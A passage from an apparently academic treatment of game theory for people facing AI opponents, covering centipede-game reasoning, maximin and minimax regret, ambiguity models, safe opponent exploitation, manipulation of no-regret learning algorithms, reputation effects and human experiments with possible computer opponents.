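We can apply this to the six-move centipede. Suppose A and B are initially commonly certain that both are self-interested, and agree on which other objectives are possible. Suppose also that after any surprise, they still expect rational choices from then on. We describe B's possible objectives by δ, the weight B puts on A's payoff. Backward and strong rationalizability both give the results in the table.

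| Objectives on the list besides self-interest | Steps at which the game can end |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| B has any δ from −1 up to, but not including, 7/11 | 1 |
| B maximises the total payoff | 1 to 3 |
| Either player maximises the total payoff | 1 to 5 |

In the third row, B's pass at step 2 can convince A that B maximises the total, and A would then pass at step 3. A self-interested B may count on this and pass. If A expects B to do so, A passes at step 1, planning to take 90 at step 3. B is then wrong about what A will do at step 3, which these solutions allow but an equilibrium wouldn't. In the last row, a self-interested B may also pass at step 4, hoping that A will pass at step 5 to raise the total to 240.

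A developer can restore the prediction that A takes at step 1 by excluding every objective or fixed rule that would make the AI pass at step 4. The developer doesn't need to establish the AI's exact objective or show that it isn't hostile. The same exclusion also helps in equilibrium, where it more than doubles how probable a generous B must be before A passes at step 1.

But showing that an objective is very unlikely does not exclude it. If a developer shows that its AI has only a one-in-a-million chance of being generous, A may still conclude that the AI is generous once it has passed. To rule out generosity, A needs evidence that still holds after a surprise, and B needs to know that A has this evidence.

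Narrowing the list makes the AI easier to predict but doesn't necessarily make anyone better off. In this game, it brings back the poor outcome of (30, 10).

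## What should a player do who cannot put odds on the AI's type?

The thresholds in the earlier sections, such as the 6.5% doubt that justifies passing at step 1, help A only if A can estimate how likely each type of B is. Someone who meets an unfamiliar AI system may have no basis for an estimate. In one class of games, A doesn't need one, because backward induction protects A against every possible opponent.

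### When one side's gain is the other's loss

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. The six-move centipede becomes zero-sum if both players care only about finishing ahead, so that each player's score is their own money minus the other's. The table again runs from the last step to the first.

| Step | Mover | A's score if the mover takes | Score A can guarantee after a pass | Score A can guarantee at this step |
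|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | B | −120 | 0 | −120 |
| 5 | A | 100 | −120 | 100 |
| 4 | B | −80 | 100 | −80 |
| 3 | A | 60 | −80 | 60 |
| 2 | B | −40 | 60 | −40 |
| 1 | A | 20 | −40 | 20 |

The guarantees in the last column hold whatever B wants and however B plays. The proof is by induction from the end of the game, where the score is fixed. At each earlier step, the proof assumes that A already has a guarantee for the next step. If A moves, A can guarantee the larger of the two numbers by choosing it. If B moves, A is sure of at least the smaller. The same argument works for every finite two-player zero-sum game with perfect information. At each of A's moves, A chooses the branch with the highest guaranteed score, and at each of B's moves, A relies only on the lowest.

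Backward induction gives the same numbers, because a self-interested B would choose whatever is worst for A. The number at the start, here 20, is called the value of the game. A scores at least 20 against any other B, even one that knows A's whole strategy in advance.

In games with hidden cards, an equilibrium strategy usually has to randomise, but it gives the same guarantee on average. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) credits this property for the superhuman poker programs of the last decade. In zero-sum games where both players choose at once, common belief in rationality doesn't always lead to maximin play. *Rationalizability and Observability* (Penta and Zuazo-Garin, 2018) shows that maximin becomes the robust prediction if the players may doubt, even at a very high order of belief, that their choices are secret. A player whose choice might leak should pick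 the option with the best worst case, and an opponent who expects this should respond accordingly.

The strategy that gives A this guarantee may fail to profit from a weak opponent. If B always passes, A could finish 100 ahead by taking at step 5, but the backward-induction strategy still stops with A 20 ahead. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that optimal strategies in general may not take advantage of any of the opponent's mistakes.

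### Why the guarantee weakens in other games

Outside zero-sum games, the proof fails at B's moves because backward induction assumes that B will choose what is best for B, which may be far from the worst choice for A. In Rosenthal's million-dollar game, player 1 turns down even $900,000 and can end up with nothing if player 2 is hostile or confused. An entrant in the chain-store game loses money if the monopolist fights, whereas staying out guarantees 0.

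In the ordinary centipede, the backward-induction strategy does guarantee A 30, but this safety may cost A up to 120.

### Two rules that need no probabilities

Maximin is one way to choose without odds. Another is minimax regret, which Leonard Savage and Jürg Niehans independently introduced into decision theory. A's regret is the difference between what A gets and the most A could have got against the same B. Under minimax regret, A chooses the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. The table gives A's payoff in the ordinary six-move game for every pair of plans, with the regret in brackets.

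| A's plan | B takes at step 2 | B takes at step 4 | B takes at step 6 | B never takes | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take at step 1 | 30 (0) | 30 (60) | 30 (120) | 30 (120) | **30** | 120 |
| Take at step 3 | 20 (10) | 90 (0) | 90 (60) | 90 (60) | 20 | 60 |
| Take at step 5 | 20 (10) | 40 (50) | 150 (0) | 150 (0) | 20 | **50** |
| Never take | 20 (10) | 40 (50) | 60 (90) | 0 (150) | 0 | 150 |

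Under maximin, A takes at once. Under minimax regret, A passes until step 5, because that plan has the lowest maximum regret, 50. A's regret reaches 50 if B takes at step 4, since A could have taken 90 at step 3. Reapplying either rule at step 3 doesn't change what it prescribes.

Waiting until step 5 is only slightly better than taking at step 3. If A can randomise, it can reduce the largest expected regret to about 27 by always passing at step 1 and then passing at step 3 with probability 6/11.

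Minimax regret uses no probabilities, but it depends on what A considers possible. If A can rule out every B that would pass at step 4, the last two columns for B's plans disappear. Taking at step 3 then has a largest regret of 10, compared with 50 for waiting until step 5 and 60 for taking at once. Evidence about what an AI will never do can therefore help A even if A still can't put odds on the remaining possibilities.

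The rule also has a well-known flaw in that adding an option A doesn't want can change what A chooses. Suppose someone offers A the chance to leave the game for a bet that pays 120 if B plans to take at step 4 and nothing otherwise. The bet's largest regret is 150, so A declines it. But the offer raises the best possible result against a B who plans to take at step 4 from 90 to 120, so the largest regret from waiting until step 5 rises to 80. A now prefers to take at step 3, where the largest regret is still 60, though it is hard to see why an offer A rejects should make A trust B less.

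### If both players minimise regret

In *Iterated Regret Minimization*, Halpern and Pass (2008) turned the rule into a prediction for games. Each player first discards every strategy that doesn't minimise regret. The players then recalculate regret using only the remaining strategies and discard again, repeating this until they have no more strategies to discard.

In the six-move centipede, a single round is enough. B's largest regret is 60 for planning to take at step 4, 70 for step 6, 120 for step 2 and 180 for never taking, so B plans to take at step 4. A plans to take at step 5, so the game ends at step 4 with (40, 120). Both players do better than they would under backward induction, which gives (30, 10).

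In another version that Halpern and Pass study, a player who stops the game at step *t* gets *t*, and the other gets *t* minus a fixed penalty. With 20 steps and a penalty of 4, the first round of regret minimisation leaves player 1 two options, stopping at step 17 or 19, and leaves player 2 steps 18 and 20. After the second round, only 17 and 18 remain, so the game ends at step 17. With a penalty of 10, it ends at step 11. Under backward induction, player 1 would stop at step 1 in both cases. If the payoffs grow exponentially instead, regret minimisers continue to the end.

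These outcomes are not equilibria, since a player who knew the other's plan would stop one step before it. Halpern and Pass accept this because their players don't know each other's strategies. They justify the repeated rounds with beliefs that give less weight to the opponent's reasoning as it gets more sophisticated. A player gives most weight to a belief that assumes nothing about the opponent, a tiny weight to the belief that the opponent is a regret minimiser, a much tinier weight to the belief that the opponent also thinks others are regret minimisers, and so on. Each further belief only breaks ties among the strategies that the earlier ones allow.

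That is nearly the opposite of common knowledge of rationality, and it reasonably describes someone who knows very little about an AI. It gives A less reason to predict that the AI will take at step 4, because that prediction depends on the AI minimising regret too. Minimising regret therefore makes more sense for A as a way to choose moves than as a way to predict B's.

### Ambiguity about an irrational opponent

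Economists call uncertainty ambiguous when people can't assign probabilities to the possibilities. Rothe's *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games* combines this idea with equilibrium. Each player allows a probability ε that the other isn't rational, but makes no assumption about how an irrational player behaves. A player values each move at 1 − ε times its payoff against a rational opponent, plus ε times its worst possible payoff.

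After each move by B, A updates ε as if an irrational B would certainly have made that move. If a rational B makes the move with probability p, the new value is ε / (ε + (1 − ε)p). A uses equilibrium reasoning as long as B stays on the expected path. A move that no rational B would make raises ε to 1, and from then on A considers only the worst case and plays maximin.

In the centipede, this leads to taking at every step, however large ε is. If A passes at step 1, A gets 20 if B is rational, because B then takes at step 2, and 20 in the worst case if B is irrational. If B passes, A is certain that B is irrational and takes 90 at step 3, since passing might bring only 40. Rothe reaches the backward-induction strategies without assuming that players still believe in each other's rationality after a surprise, an assumption Binmore objected to in the usual argument. The same approach leads players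 to defect throughout the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

In other games, Rothe's approach departs from backward induction. Suppose an AI can take a sure 4 or enter a stage where it and a person choose simultaneously. One of the AI's choices there is better for it whatever the person does, but gives it at most 3. The person can play safe for 0, or gamble and get 1 if the AI makes its better choice and −99 if it doesn't. Under subgame perfection, the person gambles, because a rational AI would make the better choice. But an AI that has entered the stage has given up 4 for at most 3, so Rothe's player no longer counts on it to make the better choice and plays safe.

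The usual objection to maximin is that it is too cautious. In the centipede, it protects A from a loss of 10 but gives up a possible gain of 120, and it gives the same advice whether a generous B is rare or common. A player using ordinary probabilities would act this way only if they thought B almost certain to take. Rothe replies that A need not believe B is out to hurt A, only that B might do the most harmful thing, perhaps by chance. A can't rule this out because a theory of rational play places no limits on irrational play.

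The reply is convincing when the worst case is −99 and the most A can gain is 1. It is less convincing when A risks 10, and Rothe admits that complete aversion to uncertainty is extreme. People also depart from rational play in systematic ways, so A may know enough to rule out some possibilities. A reputation for caution can also work against a player. If the AI's sure payoff in Rothe's example is 2 instead of 4, and ε is above 1%, the person always plays safe, so a rational AI can enter the stage and collect 3.

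Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2017), in *Ambiguity and the Centipede Game*, allow for optimism as well. Each player has a best guess about the opponent's strategy but doesn't fully trust it. With *m* for the amount of ambiguity and α for pessimism, both between 0 and 1, a plan is worth

(1 − *m*) × expected payoff + *m* × [α × worst payoff + (1 − α) × best payoff].

If the opponent makes a move that the best guess ruled out, *m* rises to 1. Players also anticipate how such changes will affect their own later choices.

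In this centipede game, a player who passes loses 1 if the opponent takes at the next step, and gains 2 if the opponent passes and the player takes at the step after that. A player who has no idea of the odds will therefore pass only if they put a weight of more than 1/3 on the good outcome. If α is above 2/3, both players take at every step. If *m*(1 − α) is above 1/3, both pass until the last step. Estimates from an earlier experiment put both *m* and α at about one half. With those values, the game ends at one of the last three steps, however long it is.

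We can apply the same formula to A in the six-move game. Suppose A's best guess is that B will take at step 2, and *m* and α are both one half. If B passes instead, A has no idea at step 3 what B will do next. A then values another pass at 95, midway between 40 and 150, and prefers it to taking 90. Passing at step 1 is therefore worth 52.5, more than the sure 30 from taking. With *m* still at one half, A passes at step 1 whenever α is below 5/7. With α at 1, A takes at once, as in Rothe's model. So ambiguity about the AI overturns backward induction here only if A also gives some weight to the best case.

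Eichberger and colleagues see this as an improvement on the models with irrational types, because an analyst can't choose a suitable type without first seeing how people depart from equilibrium. Their model replaces that choice with two numbers. The analyst still needs a basis for those numbers, though, and estimates of how people respond to other kinds of uncertainty may not apply to a person facing an AI.

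### Exploiting weak opponents safely

If A meets the same AI many times, A has options between full caution and a gamble. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the dilemma for zero-sum games. An equilibrium strategy is too conservative against a weak opponent, but the best reply to an estimated model of the opponent can do badly if the model is wrong.

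Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, found a compromise, after conjecturing in earlier work that none existed. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain the method. A player keeps a running account of "gifts", meaning the expected amounts by which the opponent's mistakes have put the player ahead of the value of the game. The account starts at zero, and the condition for safety is

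value of the game − worst expected payoff of the strategy ≤ gifts in the account.

After each round, the player adds the strategy's expected payoff to the account and subtracts the value of the game. If part of the opponent's strategy is still hidden, the player assumes the most damaging strategy consistent with what the opponent did. The account can't fall below zero, so over the whole series the player expects at least the value of the game per round, whoever the opponent is.

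Suppose A and the AI repeatedly play the zero-sum version of the centipede, taking turns to move first. When the AI moves first, the game's value to A is −20. If the AI then passes at step 1, A takes at step 2 and finishes 40 ahead, a gift of 60 relative to that value.

In the next game A moves first, and the value is 20. If A passes at step 1 and plans to take at step 3, its worst score is −40. That is 60 below the value, which the 60 in A's account just covers. If the AI takes at step 2, the account returns to zero. If the AI passes, A takes at step 3 and finishes 60 ahead, which is 40 above the value. The account then rises to 100, just enough for A to wait until step 5 the next time it moves first.

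Safe exploitation is possible only if the opponent can make mistakes against an equilibrium strategy. If A always moved first, A's equilibrium strategy would end every game at step 1. The AI would never move, so it could never make a mistake that gave A extra payoff to risk.

Later work relaxes these conditions. For games too large to solve exactly, Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the player already has. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* uses "adaptation safety", which requires that a player who exploits an opponent not become easier to exploit than before. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) sets a fixed limit on expected loss that covers even moves a player makes only to learn about the opponent.

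Li and Huang also use a fixed budget. Their program builds a model of the opponent from observed play, finds a strategy that exploits it, and calculates that strategy's worst case before using it. If the worst case exceeds the budget, the program tries a more cautious strategy. An error in the model can therefore reduce the program's gains but can't make the worst case exceed the budget. Against 24 scripted opponents in Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker, the program eventually gained 6.2 times as much as a method that waits for strong evidence before exploiting anyone. A simpler method modelled opponents the same way but mixed the exploiting strategy with the equilibrium one, and its worst case was 13.6 times the budget.

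A can do something similar in the ordinary centipede, where taking at step 1 guarantees 30. If A passes at step 1 and plans to take at step 3 or step 5, A gives up at most 10. A can therefore test the AI in one game out of ten and still average at least 29 per game. The first time the AI passes at step 2, A can take 90, and the extra 60 is enough to cover the losses from six more tests. The worst-case average holds even if the AI changes how it plays, although what A learned from earlier tests may then be out of date.

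## What changes if the AI is still learning?

An AI can learn or change in three ways, and they need different models.

Harsanyi's types already cover an AI that updates its beliefs about A within a single game, as a language model can do when it reads the earlier moves in its prompt.

The AI may also adjust its strategy over many games, as some pricing and bidding algorithms do. Evolutionary models and the theory of no-regret learning describe how players adjust, which equilibrium models leave out because they assume that each player already predicts the other's strategy.

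Finally, the AI may stay the same until its developer replaces it with a new version. Reputation models can handle this if they include a chance that the player's type changes between games.

### How often can a committed player surprise a learner?

A player who sticks to one action can teach others to expect it. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) proved that this is how a patient player facing a series of one-time opponents can do nearly as well as a committed one. The proof works by counting surprises, much like the argument that limits how many entrants test a monopolist in the chain-store game. Wolitzky derives the general limit in a few lines.

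Let p be the prior probability that the player is committed to the action. Before each round, the learner expects the committed action with some probability P, counting every type that might choose it. If the action then occurs, Bayes' rule gives

new belief in commitment = old belief / P.

Suppose the action counts as a surprise if P was below c. Each surprise then multiplies the belief by more than 1/c, and the other rounds never lower it. After k surprises, the belief is at least p/cᵏ. Since it can't exceed 1,

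k ≤ log p / log c.

*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) uses the example of a firm that chooses high or low effort while each customer chooses a customised or standard product. Here the firm is an AI service. The payoffs are for the service and the customer, in that order.

| | Customised product | Standard product |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | (2, 3) | (0, 2) |
| **Low effort** | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

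Low effort always earns the service 1 more than high effort. If the last customer is known, backward induction therefore predicts low effort and standard products throughout, so the service earns 100 from 100 customers.

A customer prefers the customised product if the chance of high effort is above one half, so c is 1/2. If p is 1%, log p / log c is 6.6, so at most six customers can be surprised. A service that always makes high effort therefore earns 2 from at least 94 of the 100 customers, or 188. A self-interested service could do the same, so it earns at least 188 in every equilibrium. If p is one in a million, at most 19 customers can be surprised, and the service still earns at least 162.

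The customers never have to be convinced that the service is committed, only that it will make a high effort next time.

Either side can teach the other. A firm that always honours its quotes could teach a series of AI purchasing agents to rely on them, provided each agent can see the firm's record.

However, the learners must care only about their own encounter. As Wolitzky explains, a learner who will meet the teacher again may suspect that the teacher will turn hostile as soon as the learner responds. The teacher can't refute this suspicion by repeating the committed action, because the learner hasn't responded yet.

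Two equally patient players can fail to teach each other even when they want the same thing. Suppose both earn 1 if they both choose a particular action and 0 otherwise, and each has a small chance of being committed to that action. According to Wolitzky, Cripps and Thomas showed in 1997 that there is an equilibrium in which both earn almost nothing if the players are patient enough and the chance is small enough.

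The 1989 theorem also assumes that both players choose simultaneously in each encounter. Levine and Fudenberg note that sequential games need a weaker result, because different strategies can produce the same observed moves.

Suppose A plays the six-move centipede against a series of opponents. A would like a reputation for always passing, because each B would then wait until step 6 and A would get 60. But if B takes at step 2, nobody sees what A would have done at step 3. Later opponents also take at step 2 if they think an A who passes at step 1 is more than twice as likely to take at step 3 as to pass. A could go on passing at step 1 forever, getting 20 each time, and opponents would never learn what it would do at step 3.

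### Wrong beliefs that experience never corrects

Learners in general may never correct a false belief if acting on it keeps them from testing it. Suppose a firm believes that an AI monopolist would fight if it entered the market. The firm stays out, so it doesn't find out whether the AI would fight, and it may stay out forever even though backward induction leads to entering.

*Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) describes such steady states. In a self-confirming equilibrium, players correctly predict the moves that occur and respond optimally to their beliefs at the positions they reach, but they can be wrong about what would happen at other positions.

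With three players, untested wrong beliefs can lead to outcomes that no Nash equilibrium allows. Suppose two firms can each hand a decision to the same AI. The first would gain if the AI chose left, and the second if it chose right. If the first expects right and the second expects left, neither hands over the decision, so neither finds out whether it was wrong.

In the six-move centipede, a self-confirming equilibrium leads to the backward-induction outcome, for the same reason that every Nash equilibrium does. But A can still be wrong about B. If B is an AI that would always pass, it never gets to move, so A keeps taking 30 when it could have had 150. A discovers its mistake only if it occasionally passes as an experiment.

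Dekel and colleagues propose a stricter version for players who know each other's payoffs, called rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium. Each player's strategy must be optimal at every position that the strategy itself doesn't rule out, and everyone must expect this of everyone else. The monopolist's strategy can't rule out entry, so it must include the best response to entry, which is to acquiesce. The other firm can work this out, so it enters.

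The refinement doesn't require players to plan sensibly for positions that their own earlier moves rule out. Suppose A can stop, giving both players 2, or continue. If A continues, B can stop, giving both players 1, or pass the move back to A, who then chooses between giving both players 3 and giving both 0. Backward induction gives both players 3.

But A may always stop at the start because A expects B to stop next. B may think that if A unexpectedly continued, A would have unusual objectives and would choose 0. The refinement allows this because A never makes a second move after stopping at the start.

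If each player moves at most once along any path, the refinement agrees with backward induction whenever the backward-induction solution is unique. Dekel and colleagues also prove that the refinement is robust to small doubts about payoffs if the doubts about different players are independent. They suggest that people in experiments may settle into any self-confirming equilibrium if they don't know each other's payoffs, but should reach only the stricter kind if they do.

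### Cooperation that fades and returns

Evolutionary models describe how populations of strategies change. Ponti (2000), in *Cycles of Learning in the Centipede Game*, proved that all continuous-time processes in which higher-earning strategies spread faster converge to the backward-induction solution of the centipede game. But that solution is unstable, and more so in longer games.

The six-move game shows how this instability can arise. When every A takes at step 1, no B ever moves, so all of B's plans earn the same and the population of Bs can drift among them. Once more than 1/13 of Bs pass every time, A earns more by waiting until step 5 than by taking at once. This is the same threshold as for A's doubt when nobody imitates. As more As wait, taking at step 4 becomes B's best plan. Taking at step 3 then becomes best for A, and so on back to step 1, where the drift can begin again. The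 threshold is lower in longer games, so less drift is enough to restart the cycle.

An AI that uses reinforcement learning becomes more likely to repeat choices that led to high payoffs. It has an additional problem, because it may see only the payoff of the plan it used. Suppose an AI in A's position starts against opponents who take at step 2. It gets 30 from taking at once and 20 from every other plan, so it learns to take at once. If the opponents later begin to pass, the AI won't notice unless it keeps trying other plans.

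Nachbar (1989) argued in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* that Axelrod's well-known simulation favoured cooperation because it allowed only a limited set of strategies. That set had many equilibria of pure cooperation and none of pure defection. In Nachbar's own simulations, which kept the equilibria of the finite game, cooperation eventually died out, but partial cooperation could last a long time.

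A simple calculation shows why it can take so long. Suppose the game has 100 rounds, and each round gives both players 1 if they cooperate, or 1.5 to a lone defector and −1 to a lone cooperator. In the initial population, every player cooperates until the opponent defects, so each earns 100. A player who defects only in the last round earns 100.5 against them, half a percent more. If strategies spread in proportion to their payoffs, last-round defectors need more than 1,200 generations to grow from 0.1% of the population to half. Players who defect from round 99 can then spread in the same way, and so on. An AI whose training stops during this process may cooperate for most of the game, even though further training would have removed the cooperation.

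### What can an informed player gain from a learning algorithm?

So far, nobody has tried to exploit how the learner learns. Research on such exploitation usually assumes that the learner uses a no-regret algorithm. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) defines regret as the gap between the algorithm's average payoff and that of the best single action in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm brings this gap to zero over time, whatever the opponent does.

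One example is exponential weights, which gives higher probability to actions that would have earned more so far. With three actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its regret after 1,000 rounds is at most 0.07 per round.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much an informed player can earn against a no-regret learner. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by announcing a strategy, possibly a random one, and letting the other player respond optimally. Under mild assumptions, the informed player can always get almost this much per round by repeating the Stackelberg strategy.

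Sometimes it can get more. In the following game, adapted from theirs, A is the informed player and the AI is the learner.

| | AI plays left | AI plays middle | AI plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays top** | (0, 0.1) | (−2, −1) | (−2, 0) |
| **A plays bottom** | (0, −1) | (−2, 1) | (2, 0) |

A's Stackelberg value is 0. A can earn 2 only if the AI plays right, but the AI prefers middle if A announces bottom with probability above one half. If that probability is one half or less, A's gains from bottom are no larger than its losses from top.

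Now suppose the AI always plays the action that would have earned the most so far. A plays top for 500 rounds and then bottom for 500. The table shows what each of the AI's actions would have earned by then.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | What the AI plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | |

The AI plays right in about 450 rounds, and A gets 2 in each of them, which averages 0.9 per round over the whole game. The AI earns 0 in total. No single action played in every round would have earned it more, so by the usual measure it has no regret. But it would have earned 450 more if it had played middle each time it played right.

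Swap regret measures this kind of loss by comparing the algorithm's payoff with what it would have earned if, every time it played a given action, it had played a specific alternative instead. Deng and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's swap regret per round shrinks to zero, its opponent can't earn more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run.

To see why, take all the rounds in which the AI played right and average A's choices in them. If swap regret is low, right must be nearly the best reply to that average. A therefore earned about as much in those rounds as it would have by announcing the average as its strategy, and no announced strategy can earn more than the Stackelberg value. The same holds for the AI's other actions.

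Hartline describes a standard way to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. An ordinary no-regret algorithm is enough if the learner has only two actions or the game is zero-sum.

Without this protection, the losses can be severe. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 result by Braverman and colleagues that a seller can take the entire gain from trade when the buyer uses a standard learning algorithm.

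Low swap regret can also make an AI easier to teach when an informed player doesn't know the best strategy to commit to and has to find it through play. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game where, against learners that follow past averages, the number of rounds needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of actions. Against any learner with no swap regret, the number grows only polynomially.

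Regret treats the opponent's moves as fixed, so it ignores how the opponent would have responded to different play. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above, defecting always earns at least 0.5 more in the current round. A no-regret algorithm therefore learns to defect in nearly every round, even against tit-for-tat, where steady cooperation would earn about 1 per round. Its play ends up close to the backward-induction prediction, though it doesn't reason back from a last round.

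### Do these results carry over to sequential games?

Deng and colleagues prove their results for repeated games in which both players choose at the same time. We can apply the same idea to the centipede by treating each complete game as one round and each complete plan as one action. Suppose the learner finds out after every game what each of its plans would have earned. The table shows the best strategy for each teacher to commit to.

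| Teacher | Teacher's strategy | Learner's best reply | Average payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass at steps 1 and 3, then take at step 5 with probability just under 6/13 | Wait until step 6 | About (101, 120) |
| B | Pass at step 2, then take at step 4 with probability just under 6/11 | Wait until step 5 | About (90, 88) |

Both players do far better than the (30, 10) that backward induction predicts, whichever of them is the AI. But the learner needs a lot of information. If an AI in B's position takes at step 4, it doesn't normally find out what A would have done at step 5, so it may never discover that waiting would give it a higher payoff.

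Protecting a learner from manipulation is also harder in sequential games. *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) proves a limit on how quickly a learner can achieve low swap regret when that regret counts the gains from replacing any complete plan with any other.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues avoid this difficulty with a weaker measure, profile swap regret. They split the average record of play into pairs of strategies, one for the learner and one for the opponent. They add up what the learner could have gained by responding optimally within each pair, and use the split that makes this total smallest. A learning algorithm is safe from manipulation if and only if this measure becomes negligible per game.

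They also give an efficient algorithm that keeps the opponent's total gain above the Stackelberg value from growing faster than the square root of the number of games, so the average excess per game shrinks to zero. This result covers repeated sequential games, but only if the learner sees the opponent's whole strategy after each game. A learner that sees only what each alternative would have earned needs a stricter measure. An AI that takes at step 1 and sees nothing more has neither kind of information.

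The protection can also weaken when the players have budgets or when there are several learners. With budgets, a learner can no longer guarantee low regret, according to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026). *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers several sellers whose pricing algorithms face the owner of an online marketplace. The owner may still manipulate the algorithms as a group, even if each one has no swap regret.

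Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that protect the sellers jointly, but these algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. The researchers show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient alternative exists for games in general.

Facing several learners can hurt the informed player too. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which a player earns less than the Stackelberg value against two no-regret learners.

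### When a new version replaces the old one

If an AI stays fixed until its developer replaces it, customers may not know which version they are facing. Mailath and Samuelson describe models in which a new player may replace the current one after any round without the customers seeing it. The new player's type is drawn from the original prior.

In the product example, suppose there is a 1% chance of replacement after each customer and a 1% chance that a new version is committed to high effort. Whatever has happened so far, the next customer must assign at least a one-in-10,000 chance that a committed version has just arrived. Allowing for further replacements, a run of high effort can surprise at most 14 of the next 100 customers. Without replacements, the limit was six, but it applied only to a run of high effort from the start. A service can therefore still win customers back even if its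 predecessor always made a low effort.

The possibility of replacement can also help keep a competent version working hard. Suppose customers see only whether the result was good, which depends partly on luck, and the service is either competent or incapable of high effort. In one such model, Mailath and Samuelson find that a competent service can keep making high effort if the extra expense is small enough and customers always fear that an incompetent version has replaced it. Without this fear, customers become so sure of its competence that one bad result hardly changes their minds, and high effort stops being worthwhile.

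If the developer announces each release and customers ignore the old record, the limit of six surprises applies separately to each version. A version that serves only six customers before the next release is not guaranteed to benefit from its effort.

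## What do people do when the opponent may be a machine?

A person who passes in a centipede experiment may be unsure about the opponent, as in the reputation models, but may also be generous or have made a mistake. The move looks the same in each case, so an experiment supports the models only if it is designed to distinguish doubt from generosity and error. Most of the evidence comes from people playing other people, but in a few experiments the opponent was, or might have been, a computer.

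### Early centipede experiments

McKelvey and Palfrey ran the first centipede experiment with 138 students from Caltech and Pasadena City College. Engineering & Science's *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994) describes the design. The game began with two pots, of 40 cents and 10 cents. On each turn, a player could take the larger pot and leave the smaller one to the opponent, or pass, which doubled both. Some sessions allowed four moves and others six, and some had higher stakes. Each player met everyone in the other role exactly once, so nobody could build a reputation with a particular opponent.

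According to EconPort's *The Centipede Game*, first movers took at once in just 1% of six-move games, 7% of four-move games, and 15% of games with higher stakes. Only one of the 138 students took at every opportunity, and nine never took at all. Players became more likely to take as a game went on, and games later in a session ended sooner.

These payoffs make passing attractive. At step 1, a player who passes loses 20 cents if the opponent takes next, but gains $1.20 if the opponent passes and the player then takes. A self-interested player should pass if the chance that the opponent will pass is above one in seven. A has the same threshold at step 1 of the six-move game used so far, but in this game it stays at one in seven until the last move.

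Generosity also costs little in this experiment. At the last of four moves, passing costs the mover $1.60 and gives the opponent an extra $5.60, so anyone who puts a weight δ above 2/7 on the opponent's payoff should pass. That threshold is lower than in the game used so far, where a B who expects A to take at step 5 passes at step 4 only if δ is above 7/11. The experiment therefore can't show whether people passed because they were generous or because they expected others to be.

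McKelvey and Palfrey first explained the results with a small share of altruists, whom the other players imitate. They and Mark Fey then tested this explanation using a game in which the total never grows. The two pots start equal, and each pass moves a quarter of the smaller one into the larger. A generous player has no reason to pass, because the first player can end the game immediately with an even split. More than half of the games still went beyond the first step, but all ended early.

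The three researchers replaced the altruists with a model of errors called quantal response equilibrium. Players in this model make mistakes less often when they would lose more by them, and they know that others do the same. The model resembles Rosenthal's example of players whose error rates depend on the stakes, and it fitted both experiments. The follow-up shows that people also pass when altruism can't be the reason, but there may still be altruists in the original game.

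In a systematic review, Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2017) found that people often cooperate in centipede games except under certain extreme conditions, and that features of the payoffs have the most influence.

### A possible tit-for-tat computer

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation theory more directly in 1993 by changing the doubt itself. Each subject made 200 choices in a prisoner's dilemma. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe the four treatments:

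- **Strangers:** subjects played 200 single rounds, so they couldn't build a reputation.
- **Partners:** subjects played 20 games of ten rounds, each game against one opponent.
- **Computer50:** this was the same as Partners, except that the opponent had a 50% chance of being a computer that played tit-for-tat.
- **Computer0:** the chance of meeting the computer was only 0.1%.

Cooperation was highest in Computer50 and lowest in Strangers. Partners and Computer0 fell in between and did not differ statistically significantly from each other. By the end of the session, more than 60% of subjects in each of the three repeated-game treatments cooperated in the first round of a game. Cooperation stayed above 50% for at least six rounds and fell below 10% in the last round.

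Of the experiments with human players described here, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of doubt about whether the opponent is a machine. Computer50 and Computer0 had the same payoffs and number of rounds, and differed only in the odds of meeting the computer. Subjects cooperated more in Computer50, and generosity and error could explain that difference only if they depended on those odds.

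But Computer50 doesn't show that people imitate tit-for-tat to build a reputation, because cooperating earns more points there even without that motive. In each round, each player earned 7 points if both cooperated and 4 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 12 and a lone cooperator 0. The table compares two plans over ten rounds, assuming every human opponent always defects.

| Plan | Points against the computer | Points against a human who always defects | Average at 50% |
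|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until the opponent defects, but defect in round 10 | 75 | 36 | 55.5 |
| Always defect | 48 | 40 | 44 |

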